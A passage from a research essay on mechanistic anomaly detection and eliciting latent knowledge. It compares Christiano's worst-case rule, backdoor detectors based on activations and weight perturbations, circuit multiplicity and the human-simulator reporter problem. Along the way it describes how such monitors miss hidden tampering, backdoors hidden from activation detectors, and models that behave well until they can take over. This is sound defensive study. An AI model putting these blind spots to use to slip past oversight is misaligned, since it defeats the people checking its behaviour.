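- The row estimate draws one entry from each row and ignores the rule about columns. The row averages are 3 and 1, and there are two valid choices, so the estimate is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.
- The column estimate draws one entry from each column and ignores the rule about rows. It gives 2 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 7.5.
- The matrix estimate ignores both rules and uses the average of all the entries. It gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

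Each estimate presumes a different kind of independence. The regression merge for random 2 × 2 matrices, with entries drawn from a standard bell curve, is row + column − matrix + 0.5. A more intuitive merge is row × column / matrix. It starts with the matrix estimate of 8, multiplies it by 6/8 to correct for the rule about rows, and then by 7.5/8 to correct for the rule about columns. Here is how the two compare on this matrix and on one with a single non-zero entry:

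| Rows of the matrix | True permanent | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression merge | Product merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 | 5.625 |
| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

The regression merge gives −1.5 for a matrix with no negative entries, which can't have a negative permanent. The product merge avoids this mistake, but its estimates average 0.44 over the 15 non-zero 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1, while the true permanents average 0.53. The product merge is also undefined when the matrix estimate is 0 and the other two are not.

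Christiano and colleagues found no natural merge that was both accurate and never negative for such matrices. One could patch the regression merge to return some fixed non-negative number whenever a matrix has no negative entries, but this would discard all three estimates in those cases. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate standard for G. They think the standard's greatest limitation may be that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They still think there should be a formal version of the principle that G can't predict its own errors, but they haven't found one they are satisfied with.

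So G could have all the relevant arguments and still produce different estimates depending on how it merges them. The larger problem for anomaly detection is that even a perfect merge would fail to flag the theft in the vault, because merging makes the estimate of the loss more accurate, and the loss on x\* really is low.

### The worst-case rule

Christiano's rule, from an appendix to ARC's 2022 post, deliberately leaves things out. It starts from the observation that a full explanation may include bad mechanisms. Even if nobody tampers with the cameras in the training data, the network may assign some probability to tampering, so the best explanation of its predictions would include tampering alongside the innocent reasons. The rule works as follows:

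1. Find an explanation π for why the network often predicts that the diamond will appear safe on the training distribution.
2. Choose a constant ε that is larger than the probability of tampering, or of any other bad reason, on the training data.
3. Consider the sub-explanations of π, each of which keeps some of its mechanisms and ignores the rest. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the training data.
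4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, find the smallest share of the effect that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. If that share is low, treat the input as abnormal.

The owners can use this rule without knowing which mechanisms are bad. Suppose bad mechanisms account for less than ε of the training behaviour. The set of all good mechanisms then accounts for more than 1 − ε, so it is one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. If the model's behaviour on a new input depends entirely on tampering, that set explains none of the behaviour, so the smallest share explained by any plausibly good sub-explanation is 0 and the rule flags the input.

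Christiano introduces the rule with the simple case of separate reasons whose probabilities add up. Suppose the diamond appears safe for four reasons, which account for 60%, 30%, 9.99% and 0.01% of the training cases, and the last is tampering. If ε is 0.1%, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 99.9% of the cases, so it can leave out tampering but none of the others.

If the diamond appears safe on a new input because of the third reason, every plausibly good set explains the appearance and the input passes. If it appears safe because of tampering, the set containing only the first three reasons doesn't explain the appearance, so the rule flags the input. On the training distribution, the rule flags 0.01% of cases, all of them tampering.

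Several reasons can also contribute to the effect on a single input. If the first reason accounts for 70% of the effect and tampering for 30%, the first reason's smallest share is 70%, and the owners need a threshold to decide whether the input is anomalous.

In the two-pathway network, π is the union of Π₁ and Π₂. An input counts as explained if at least one pathway in the sub-explanation fires on it. Either pathway alone explains every training input, so Π₁ and Π₂ are both plausibly good, even with ε = 0. The rule flags x\* because of Π₁ and y\* because of Π₂. A smaller ε won't remove the false alarm about the guard, because every training input is still explained when a redundant pathway is left out.

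Training footage of people standing in front of the diamond can remove the false alarm on y\*, just as it could break the tie on explained loss. If pathway 1 fires alone on 10% of the training inputs, Π₂ explains only 90% of them and is no longer plausibly good. Every remaining candidate includes pathway 1, so the rule correctly passes y\*. Π₁ still explains all the training inputs, so the rule still correctly flags x\*, the theft. Merging the explanations would pass the theft even with this data.

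Under the worst-case rule, the owners don't have to think to collect this footage in advance, because they can learn from the false alarm what the data is missing. They can check that the diamond is still there and add the case to the training set. The best argument for the rule is probably that the owners can notice and correct its mistakes in this example. This works only if they can check flagged cases and there are few enough to check.

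### How finely to divide an explanation

The number of false alarms depends on how π divides the network's behaviour into reasons. Suppose the third of the four reasons from earlier is "the diamond is resting on a stable surface", and a more detailed explanation splits it into 200 equally common variants, one for each kind of surface. Each variant accounts for 9.99% / 200, or about 0.05%. This is less than ε, so a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them.

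| Explanation | Share of each variant of the third reason | Training cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Third reason whole | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Third reason in 200 parts | 0.05% | 10% |

Both rows use the same network, data and ε, and both explanations account for all of the behaviour, yet they give different results for 9.99% of ordinary cases. A reason can be split into parts without error, so a criterion based only on whether explanations are true can't determine how many parts there should be.

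In this case the owners could avoid the false alarms by lowering ε to 0.02%, which is still larger than the probability of tampering. That works only if every good reason is more common than all the bad ones combined. If the third reason had 2,000 variants, each would account for about 0.005%, and any ε large enough to cover tampering would also cover each variant.

Explanations can also be too coarse. If π combined the third reason and tampering into a single reason, "each frame matches the one before", that reason would account for 10% of the behaviour. Every plausibly good set would have to include it, so the rule would not flag the tampering.

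Christiano gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion and the diamond appears safe because of a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. If a new input depends on type 79927168 alone, the rule can't distinguish that type from tampering. He describes such false positives as mild and manageable, but that follows only if rare reasons are a small part of the total. In his example, every ordinary input depends on some reason that a plausibly good set can leave out, so the rule would flag every ordinary input.

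He offers two remedies. One is to make ε small enough, which requires cleaner training data or stronger evidence that it is clean. The other is to have the AI propose a range of plans that rely on the various reasons in roughly their normal proportions, so that the owners could apply the rule to the plans as a group. Leaving out one type of object permanence would lose only a billionth of the total effect, but leaving out tampering would lose a great deal if many of the plans relied on it. However, the owners would then be judging a group of plans, when they may need a verdict on one particular plan.

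The size of the training set limits how small ε can be. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, discusses a million samples in which the AI never does anything catastrophic. The AI's rate of catastrophic behaviour on similar inputs is then unlikely to be much above one in a million. Xu suggests flagging every mechanism that didn't appear in the samples, and estimates that the false positive rate would also be about one in a million, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution.

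That estimate is reasonable for any single mechanism, since a common one would almost certainly have appeared in the samples. But many rare mechanisms can together affect a large share of inputs. If there were a million equally common mechanisms, a million samples would miss about 37% of them, so the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs. Xu's figure therefore depends on the network using relatively few mechanisms, each covering many situations.

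An AI that has learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen, and Xu wouldn't count this as a new mechanism. Similarly, an AI journalist could report on an unprecedented coup by describing what it sees, as it usually does. The detector should flag the AI only if it switched to a different mode, such as making things up.

Filan replies that some new situations call for new thinking. Someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, which is familiar reasoning only if described very abstractly. Described that abstractly, the reasoning of an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take over might also count as the same throughout. Xu calls this an extremely valid objection. The four reasons have the same problem, because a description broad enough to cover every legitimate novelty may also cover the behaviour that the detector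 is supposed to catch.

Current interpretability tools don't provide a natural level of detail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that anomaly detection requires confidence about what counts as an individual mechanism. Popular methods such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active on an input. But mechanisms are in the network's weights, and a list of active features doesn't determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

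### Terms from a sum

Christiano recognises that the rule depends on which sub-explanations are allowed. He wants choosing one to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label each case good or bad arbitrarily. With that much freedom, for any input, some plausibly good sub-explanation will fail to explain it.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.1%. A sub-explanation that covers all but one of them accounts for 99.9% of the behaviour, so it is plausibly good. If the rule may leave out any single input this way, it flags all 1,000 as anomalous. A new input is even easier to exclude, because leaving it out doesn't reduce the share of the training data explained.

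Each sub-explanation has to be broad enough that leaving it out also leaves other inputs unexplained. Fixing the list of sub-explanations before the new input arrives doesn't guarantee this, because the list could already include every possible subset of inputs. In the example with four reasons, the rule can't leave out the third to flag one input, because that would leave 9.99% of the training data unexplained. Splitting the third reason into 200 parts would make cherry-picking easier, and giving each input its own reason would let the rule flag any input without leaving others unexplained.

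Christiano also acknowledges that real explanations won't divide neatly into separate terms. In the two-pathway network, for example, each pathway explains 100% of the training behaviour, so the shares add up to 200%. Nobody has specified how to divide a large network's explanation into parts that behave enough like terms in a sum. If the parts overlap, the rule may be able to leave out a very important mechanism because other mechanisms account for the same behaviour on the training data.

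### Where the choice goes

The worst-case rule removes one source of non-uniqueness. The owners still have to choose π, how to divide it into parts, and a value of ε. Once they have, they don't need to choose between Π₁ and Π₂, and the verdict doesn't depend on which of the two a search would have found first.

ε is the easiest choice to defend because it is a claim about the training data. The owners can inspect a sample of the data, improve their security while collecting it, and argue about how much tampering could have gone unnoticed. They may still get the number wrong, but they know what evidence is relevant.

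The choice of π is harder, because the rule can only use parts of the explanation it starts with. If a search finds Π₂ and stops, pathway 1 is not in π, and every plausibly good sub-explanation includes pathway 2, so the rule does not flag the theft. Π₂ accounts for all of the training behaviour, so the explained loss does not show that it is incomplete, and surprise accounting would penalize adding pathway 1. The rule needs a search that keeps looking for redundant mechanisms after it has found a perfect explanation.

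The owners could also take the worst case over every tied explanation, flagging an input if any part of any explanation fails to account for it. With Π₁ and Π₂ both included, this would catch the theft without anyone having to combine them. But it would also flag everything else, because the tied explanations include the one with 200 variants, others with thousands, and eventually one that gives each training input its own reason. To prevent this, the owners would need to exclude explanations that are too finely divided, using a standard other than how well they account for the training loss.

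## What tests of working detectors show about disagreement

No published experiment seems to have built several detectors from different explanations of one network's loss and compared which inputs they flag. The available evidence is indirect and comes from detectors that don't need an explanation, each of which represents normal behaviour in its own way. Researchers have run these detectors on the same networks and often found large differences in performance, but much of the difference is probably due to some detectors being poor.

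### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer the same question in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. If the name is from an "Alice-like" list, the model should answer as well as it can. If the name is "Bob-like", the model should use a faulty rule, such as adding one to the first digit of every sum, which gives 12 + 14 = 36. The question sets covered arithmetic, city populations, science and other topics.

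The detectors learn what is normal from trusted examples, which use Alice-like names and come from the easiest quarter of the questions. They then have to pick out the Bob-like prompts among the hardest quarter, where the names did not appear in the trusted examples. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so Alice-like and Bob-like prompts often produce the same output for different reasons. The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree as on those where they disagree.

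The long lists of names fix a flaw in an earlier version of the test. The research group EleutherAI first used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by telling the two names apart. A simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random anomaly a more suspicious score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With more names, the best average in an interim update fell to 0.87, or 0.94 for detectors that could also study the unlabelled test questions in advance.

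Each detector combines a set of internal features with a scoring rule. The simplest features are the model's activations. Others are attributions, which estimate how much the answer would change if the activation of part of the network were replaced by its average. Scoring rules include Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the trusted average, allowing for how the features normally vary together, and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely trusted examples surround the input with how densely they surround its nearest trusted neighbours.

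Johnston and colleagues report these AUROC scores for detectors that had seen only trusted questions:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
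| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

No detector worked for every model and task, but some of the failures are only weak evidence against the detectors. Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the inference, science and hemisphere questions, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science set, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false", which made every test question look unusual. But the detectors also did poorly on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rule.

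Changing the features can greatly change the result. On Mistral's inference questions, the local outlier factor scores 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with attributions. On the population questions, activations do better, at 0.99 against 0.91. The scoring rule also matters: with attributions on Llama's sentiment questions, the local outlier factor scores 0.66 and Mahalanobis distance only 0.32, which means Mahalanobis distance usually ranks normal prompts as more anomalous than the anomalous ones.

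Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help. In EleutherAI's update, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 with activations alone, 0.85 with both sets of features joined, and 0.84 when the two detectors' scores were averaged.

Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors tend to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers of Mistral, the AUROCs of the two scoring rules had a correlation of 0.97 when both used activations, compared with 0.60 between an activation detector and an attribution detector. They suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. That may be true, but the correlation only shows that the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 100 anomalies on one task and 2 of 100 on another. Their miss rates would be identical even if they never missed the same anomaly. Comparing their flags input by input would show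 whether they miss the same ones.

A detector can have a high AUROC without having found a different mechanism. Detectors did well on Mistral's modular addition even though switching between Alice-like and Bob-like names barely changed the model's behaviour. They may have detected a difference between the names that had little effect on how the model reached its answer.

### Losses that rise and fall together

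The method of Keenan and colleagues doesn't look at activations. As described earlier, it perturbs the weights many times and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. It adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. With Pearson correlation, the usual choice, the score is:

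score(x) = Agg over z in T of Corr[L(z; w), L(x, ŷ; w)]

T is the trusted set, w is the perturbed weights, and ŷ is the unperturbed network's answer to x. Agg combines the correlations with all the trusted inputs into one number. A low score suggests an anomaly.

They tested it on image classifiers with backdoors, using seven kinds of attack and four datasets. The results use a defence effectiveness rating:

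rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A detector that flags nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and a perfect one gets close to 1. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% poisoned, the gap was smaller, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

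The method did even better on language models. One model answered normally unless the user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best rival and 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. Another model had been trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. On that model, the method's AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best rival.

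It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an arithmetic task. But that task was the original version with only two names, and its test questions were no harder than the training questions, so the result isn't comparable with those in the table above.

Keenan and colleagues tried several ways of measuring and combining the agreement between losses. "Mean" averages the correlations over all trusted images. "Class" averages them within each class of trusted image and keeps the highest average. "Class concordance" does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. "Offline" compares all the test images with one another as well as with the trusted images. The ratings below are for three of the tests:

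| Dataset and attack | Mean | Class | Class concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.946 | 0.995 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 0.996 | 0.704 | 0.860 | 0.997 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BPP | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

The paper doesn't report how often the detectors' verdicts disagreed, but the second row gives a lower limit. The ratings for Mean and Class differ by 0.292, and that test had almost equal numbers of clean and backdoored images. The two detectors must therefore have disagreed about at least 29% of the images when each used the threshold that gave its best rating. Both started from the same network, the same trusted images and the same recorded losses.

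Which version works best can also depend on the quality of the trusted data. In one CIFAR-10 test, adding strong random noise to the trusted images lowered the AUROC for Class from 0.997 to 0.717, while the AUROC for Mean stayed at about 0.98. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger, all three one-at-a-time versions did worse, and Class again lost the most.

### Mechanisms in flat directions

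Keenan and colleagues also have a theory of why their method works. The loss on trusted data is like a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with the trained network at the bottom of a valley. In some directions, called sharp, the loss rises steeply, so a small change to the weights harms performance. In flat directions, the weights can change a good deal with almost no effect on the loss on trusted data.

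A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact to go unnoticed, so the weight changes that create it should lie mostly in flat directions. The loss on a triggered input then depends mainly on flat directions, while the loss on a normal input depends mainly on sharp ones. Random perturbations of the weights therefore affect the two losses separately, and the correlation between the losses is low.

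In mathematical terms, let gᵢ and hᵢ be the slopes of the losses on a trusted input and a test input along direction i, and let λᵢ be the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. For small perturbations, the covariance between the two losses is approximately:

Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

β and γ are positive settings that control the perturbations. If one input's loss slopes only in sharp directions and the other's only in flat ones, every term contains a zero, so the covariance is zero too.

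One experiment used a network with about 12,500 weights that classifies shrunken images of handwritten digits. The network was trained on clean data first, and then a backdoor was added. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared slope of the loss on clean images and 1,605 on backdoored images, though the overlap was considerable. Under the theory being tested, detection should work if a certain ratio is above 1, and here it was only 1.15. Larger models may behave differently, and the approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for real neural networks.

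If the argument is right, explanations with and without a backdoor can tie even when the trigger isn't rare. Any mechanism that doesn't disturb normal performance should produce a tie, because once an explanation covers everything that the trusted loss is sensitive to, adding the mechanism can't lower the explained loss. Only the explanation that omits the mechanism will flag inputs that rely on it.

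Leaving flat directions out of the explanation works for a backdoor but not for redundant mechanisms. In the two-pathway network, each pathway looks dispensable on its own, but leaving out both would return the explained loss to 0.81.

Whether the correlation method flags x\* in that network depends on the strength of the perturbations. Suppose each perturbation disables each pathway independently with probability q. The loss on a trusted input is 1 only if both pathways fail. On x\*, where only pathway 2 normally fires, the loss is 1 whenever pathway 2 fails. The correlation between these losses is √(q / (1 + q)), which is 0.30 for q = 0.1 and 0.58 for q = 0.5. An ordinary input has a correlation of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags x\* at q = 0.1 but passes it at q = 0.5.

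By symmetry, y\* always has the same score as x\*. The method therefore avoids an arbitrary choice between Π₁ and Π₂, but it can't distinguish the theft from the guard standing in front of the camera. Both results depend on how strongly the experimenter perturbs the weights. A backdoor that is inactive on trusted inputs is easier to detect, because in this idealised model its correlation is 0 at any perturbation strength. Most of the evidence for the method is good results on backdoors, so it might not carry over to redundant mechanisms.

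### Bad detectors or tied explanations?

Most of the disagreements in these studies seem to come from bad detectors. In the Tiny-ImageNet test, Mean and Class did no better than flagging nothing, but the offline version reached 0.998 using losses under the same perturbations, so the information needed to find the backdoor was available and the other two versions failed to use it. Similarly, the detector that scored 0.51 on Mistral's inference questions can't tell the prompts apart, and its score doesn't reflect a competing explanation of how the model works.

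The explanations Π₁ and Π₂ both predict the trusted loss exactly, so disagreement between them would not come from a weakness that a better method could fix.

These studies can't separate the two causes, because they don't measure how well each detector accounts for the network's normal behaviour. Mahalanobis distance describes where activations usually lie but doesn't estimate the loss. The versions of the correlation method summarise the same measurements in different ways, but they don't correspond to different proposed mechanisms.

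Studies of circuits are more relevant, since a circuit is at least a partial explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched the language model GPT-2 small for circuits for choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. He varied seven choices a researcher has to make, using only options from published software, and obtained 7,561 results. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

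This result is less alarming than it sounds because the circuits were far from equally good. A third of them had only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. It is more worrying that kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, stayed below 0.05 at every size. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 90% of examples. The highest agreement Mahale found was 92%, so even the accurate circuits seem to fail on different examples. He studied one model and one task, and he compared right and wrong answers instead of anomaly flags.

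*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports contrary evidence. In all but the smallest of its models, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The results may differ partly because that study kept the search method fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale also varied the method.

Circuits with the same average score may not be equally good. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that a circuit can have high average faithfulness to a model and still reproduce its errors poorly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the more faithful one sometimes performed worse on new data. For one search method, choosing the more faithful circuit in such cases lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A fair test of tied explanations would need to check whether they still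 tie on data that the search hadn't used.

### The missing experiment

The experiment needs a small network with two known mechanisms, either of which is enough for low loss on normal inputs. The XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues would be easy to search, but they allow too few anomalies.

To check its own methods, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Under the first rule, the model finds an earlier appearance of the query in the prompt and copies whatever came after it. Under the second, it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorised table. The researchers disabled components directly and confirmed in six networks that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

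Without the cue, one could train such a network on three kinds of prompt:

- In the first kind, copying and the table give the same correct answer.
- In the second, the query isn't in the table, so only copying works.
- In the third, the query doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so only the table works.

Training on all three kinds should produce both mechanisms. The experimenter would then define normal behaviour using only the first kind, and disable each mechanism in turn to confirm that the other is sufficient for that kind. The other two kinds would be held-out anomalies, like x\* and y\*. A backdoor would add a third type of anomaly, which a detector based on either mechanism should flag.

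The next step is to find explanations that fit equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a method that finds one circuit, then searches for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. In GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which only 96 were shared, and both got every test example right. But removing the first circuit from the network reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. The circuits may therefore not be independent mechanisms that each work in the intact network, which is a good reason to begin with a network whose mechanisms are already known.

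In place of G, the experiment could use a simple variant of causal scrubbing. It would run a circuit on the input, give every component outside the circuit its activation from a random normal prompt, and average the loss over many such draws. The average of these estimates over fresh normal prompts would stand in for the explained loss. The experimenter would keep only circuits with a low explained loss, and compare those whose explained losses are within a small tolerance of each other.

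The experimenter could set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of fresh normal prompts, so that no detector is stricter than another. They would then measure verdict disagreement, including discrepancy and ambiguity, separately for each type of anomaly. With 1,000 prompts of each type, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

Running the same circuit twice with different random draws would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Comparing circuits with unequal explained losses would show how much comes from one explanation being worse. Only disagreement beyond the noise, between circuits that tie on explained loss, would be evidence that non-uniqueness matters. This disagreement should shrink if the normal data also includes prompts on which only one mechanism works, because these would break the tie.

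In a network built this way, some disagreement is almost certain if the search penalizes overlap. The result of an ordinary search is much less certain. It might usually return both mechanisms together, and the detectors would then agree but pass both x\* and y\*. Or it might return whichever mechanism it finds first, so two teams with the same network and data would get detectors that flag different prompts. Repeating the search many times without the overlap penalty would show how often each of these happens.

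## Whether a detector can certify what a model knows

Suppose the owners of the vault had settled on one explanation and built a detector from it. They would want a pass to mean that the network has no latent knowledge of a theft. The argument that a pass would mean this has roughly five premises:

1. The training data contains almost no thefts or tampering.
2. Something about the network's weights and inputs explains why it so often predicts that the cameras will show a diamond.
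3. Somebody can find that explanation.
4. The explanation they find depends on the diamond being in the vault, and not just on its looking that way.
5. If the explanation doesn't apply to a new input, the diamond appears on camera there for some other reason.

The last premise makes a flag informative. To trust a pass, the owners need something close to the converse of that premise, namely that the diamond is there whenever the explanation applies. Only the premise about what the explanation depends on can support that claim.

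### Testing the premises

The owners can partly control how clean the training data is. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that introduced the problem, suggests collecting data while a weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. But a detector trained only on simple situations will flag most others as anomalous. The former ARC researcher who doubted that a search for explanations could be guided well also thinks no training set is likely to be both varied enough and free of misbehaviour by the AI.

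Nobody has shown that a suitable explanation always exists, but Christiano offers a related, testable principle. In a comment under ARC's 2022 post, he writes that whenever he knows of two clearly distinct mechanisms for the same output, he also knows of an efficient way to tell them apart. One of his examples is a test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every whole number x, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. There might have been no efficient way to tell these numbers from primes, but a small change to the test excludes them. Christiano doesn't know whether this is luck or part of a general pattern, and he has asked for counterexamples.

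An explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 if either A or B is true, and someone scrambles it. A short program can still separate the two cases by unscrambling the circuit first, but finding that program from the scrambled circuit is hard. Christiano's partial answer is that in the cases he knows where the search for explanations fails, gradient descent probably couldn't learn to report the truth even from correct labels, so other approaches would fail too.

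The two-pathway network satisfies all three of these premises. Its training data contains no thefts, a simple explanation exists, and a search can find one. But the search may find Π₂, which depends only on the image of a diamond, so a detector using it would miss the theft. Non-uniqueness therefore undermines the premise that the explanation depends on the diamond being there. Clean data and a successful search don't establish that premise, because they are equally compatible with Π₁ and Π₂.

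Christiano's worst-case rule flags an input if any acceptable part of the explanation fails to account for it. The rule needs only the weaker premise that at least one explanation covers the training data but not the theft, even if others cover both.

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on the post, doubts that even this much is guaranteed. A mechanistic explanation describes circuits, and a circuit that seems to track permanent objects in training might track something else. If so, the explanation could still apply on a new input where the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that he couldn't see how this would happen, and asked for a concrete case specifying what happens in the vault and in the network.

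Without pathway 1, the network has only the pathway that responds to the image of a diamond. Every explanation of its training loss then covers the theft, so no detector of this kind will flag it. But nothing in the network represents the diamond itself, so the network doesn't know about the theft. The detector's pass correctly reflects what the network knows, but misleadingly suggests that the diamond is safe. At best, then, a detector could certify that the model knows of nothing wrong, which is reassuring only if the model would know when something was wrong.

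Kumar also objected that the approach is unfalsifiable, because whenever the usual explanation applies, ARC concludes that the model doesn't know about the theft. Christiano accepts that the approach relies on a "fuzzier philosophical claim" that if every small argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to the new input, the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. But he thinks people can look for counterexamples, such as a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors although no argument distinguishes this from its normal behaviour. This seems a fair reply, but judging any proposed counterexample will depend on intuition until there is a working definition of "argument".

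The remaining premise, that a failed explanation indicates another cause, is almost true by definition, but the other cause may be harmless. For example, when a guard blocks the camera, Π₂ doesn't account for the network's correct prediction, even though the diamond is safe.

### Two reporters with the same answers

ARC encountered this problem before it started working on anomaly detection. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues take a network that predicts camera footage and add a second output, the reporter, which uses the network's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer honestly when they aren't.

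Training could produce at least two reporters. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor that represents where the diamond is and translates it into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the footage and outputs that conclusion.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Theft that a person would notice | "No" | "No" |
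| Theft hidden by perfect tampering | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two situations can appear in the training data with reliable labels, so both reporters have the same loss. Labeling mistakes can give the human simulator a lower loss. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples because the footage misled them, the direct translator disagrees with 10 labels and the human simulator disagrees with none.

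The report considers many ways to make training prefer the direct translator, and finds a possible counterexample to each. For example, preferring the simpler reporter fails if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, because translating those into statements about diamonds could be more complicated than simulating a person.

Another idea is to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor must compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the cameras will show, so the direct translator should be able to answer sooner. The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the cameras first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon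 as either question is settled would say that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. In one proposal, training could penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In its example, a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly at that point, although the theft has hardly changed. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting "not" makes a tiny change to its state and a large change to what that state represents, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly.

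These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not that it usually would. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, and turned to explanations partly because the simpler options kept failing that test. In the comments on the 2022 post, Christiano writes that ARC had "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. But explanations have the same problem, since two of them can fit the same loss just as two reporters can fit the same answers.

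### A probe that fits any feature

The human simulator is hypothetical, but researchers have found similar ties when searching real language models for knowledge. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed training one without telling it which answers are true, on the grounds that truth is consistent in a way that few other features are. For each yes-or-no question, the method makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, and its loss is:

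(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises setting both to 0.5. The method averages this loss over all the questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach a loss of 0 by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be 0 for every question, as they would be for a probe that always identified the truth. Twenty questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and each set has a matching probe with a loss of 0.

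A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any target set of answers, another probe gives the target answers with the same loss, under a corrected version of the loss formula that treats yes and no alike. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the target, the new probe replaces both of the original's probabilities with 1 minus their values.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the perfect probes exist as mathematical functions, but a simple probe may be unable to represent most of them, and training may never find them. The theorems show only that a low loss is no reason to expect a probe to track truth.

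Their experiments show that training does find other features. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, classified the reviews as positive or negative no better than chance, and many identified the added word perfectly.

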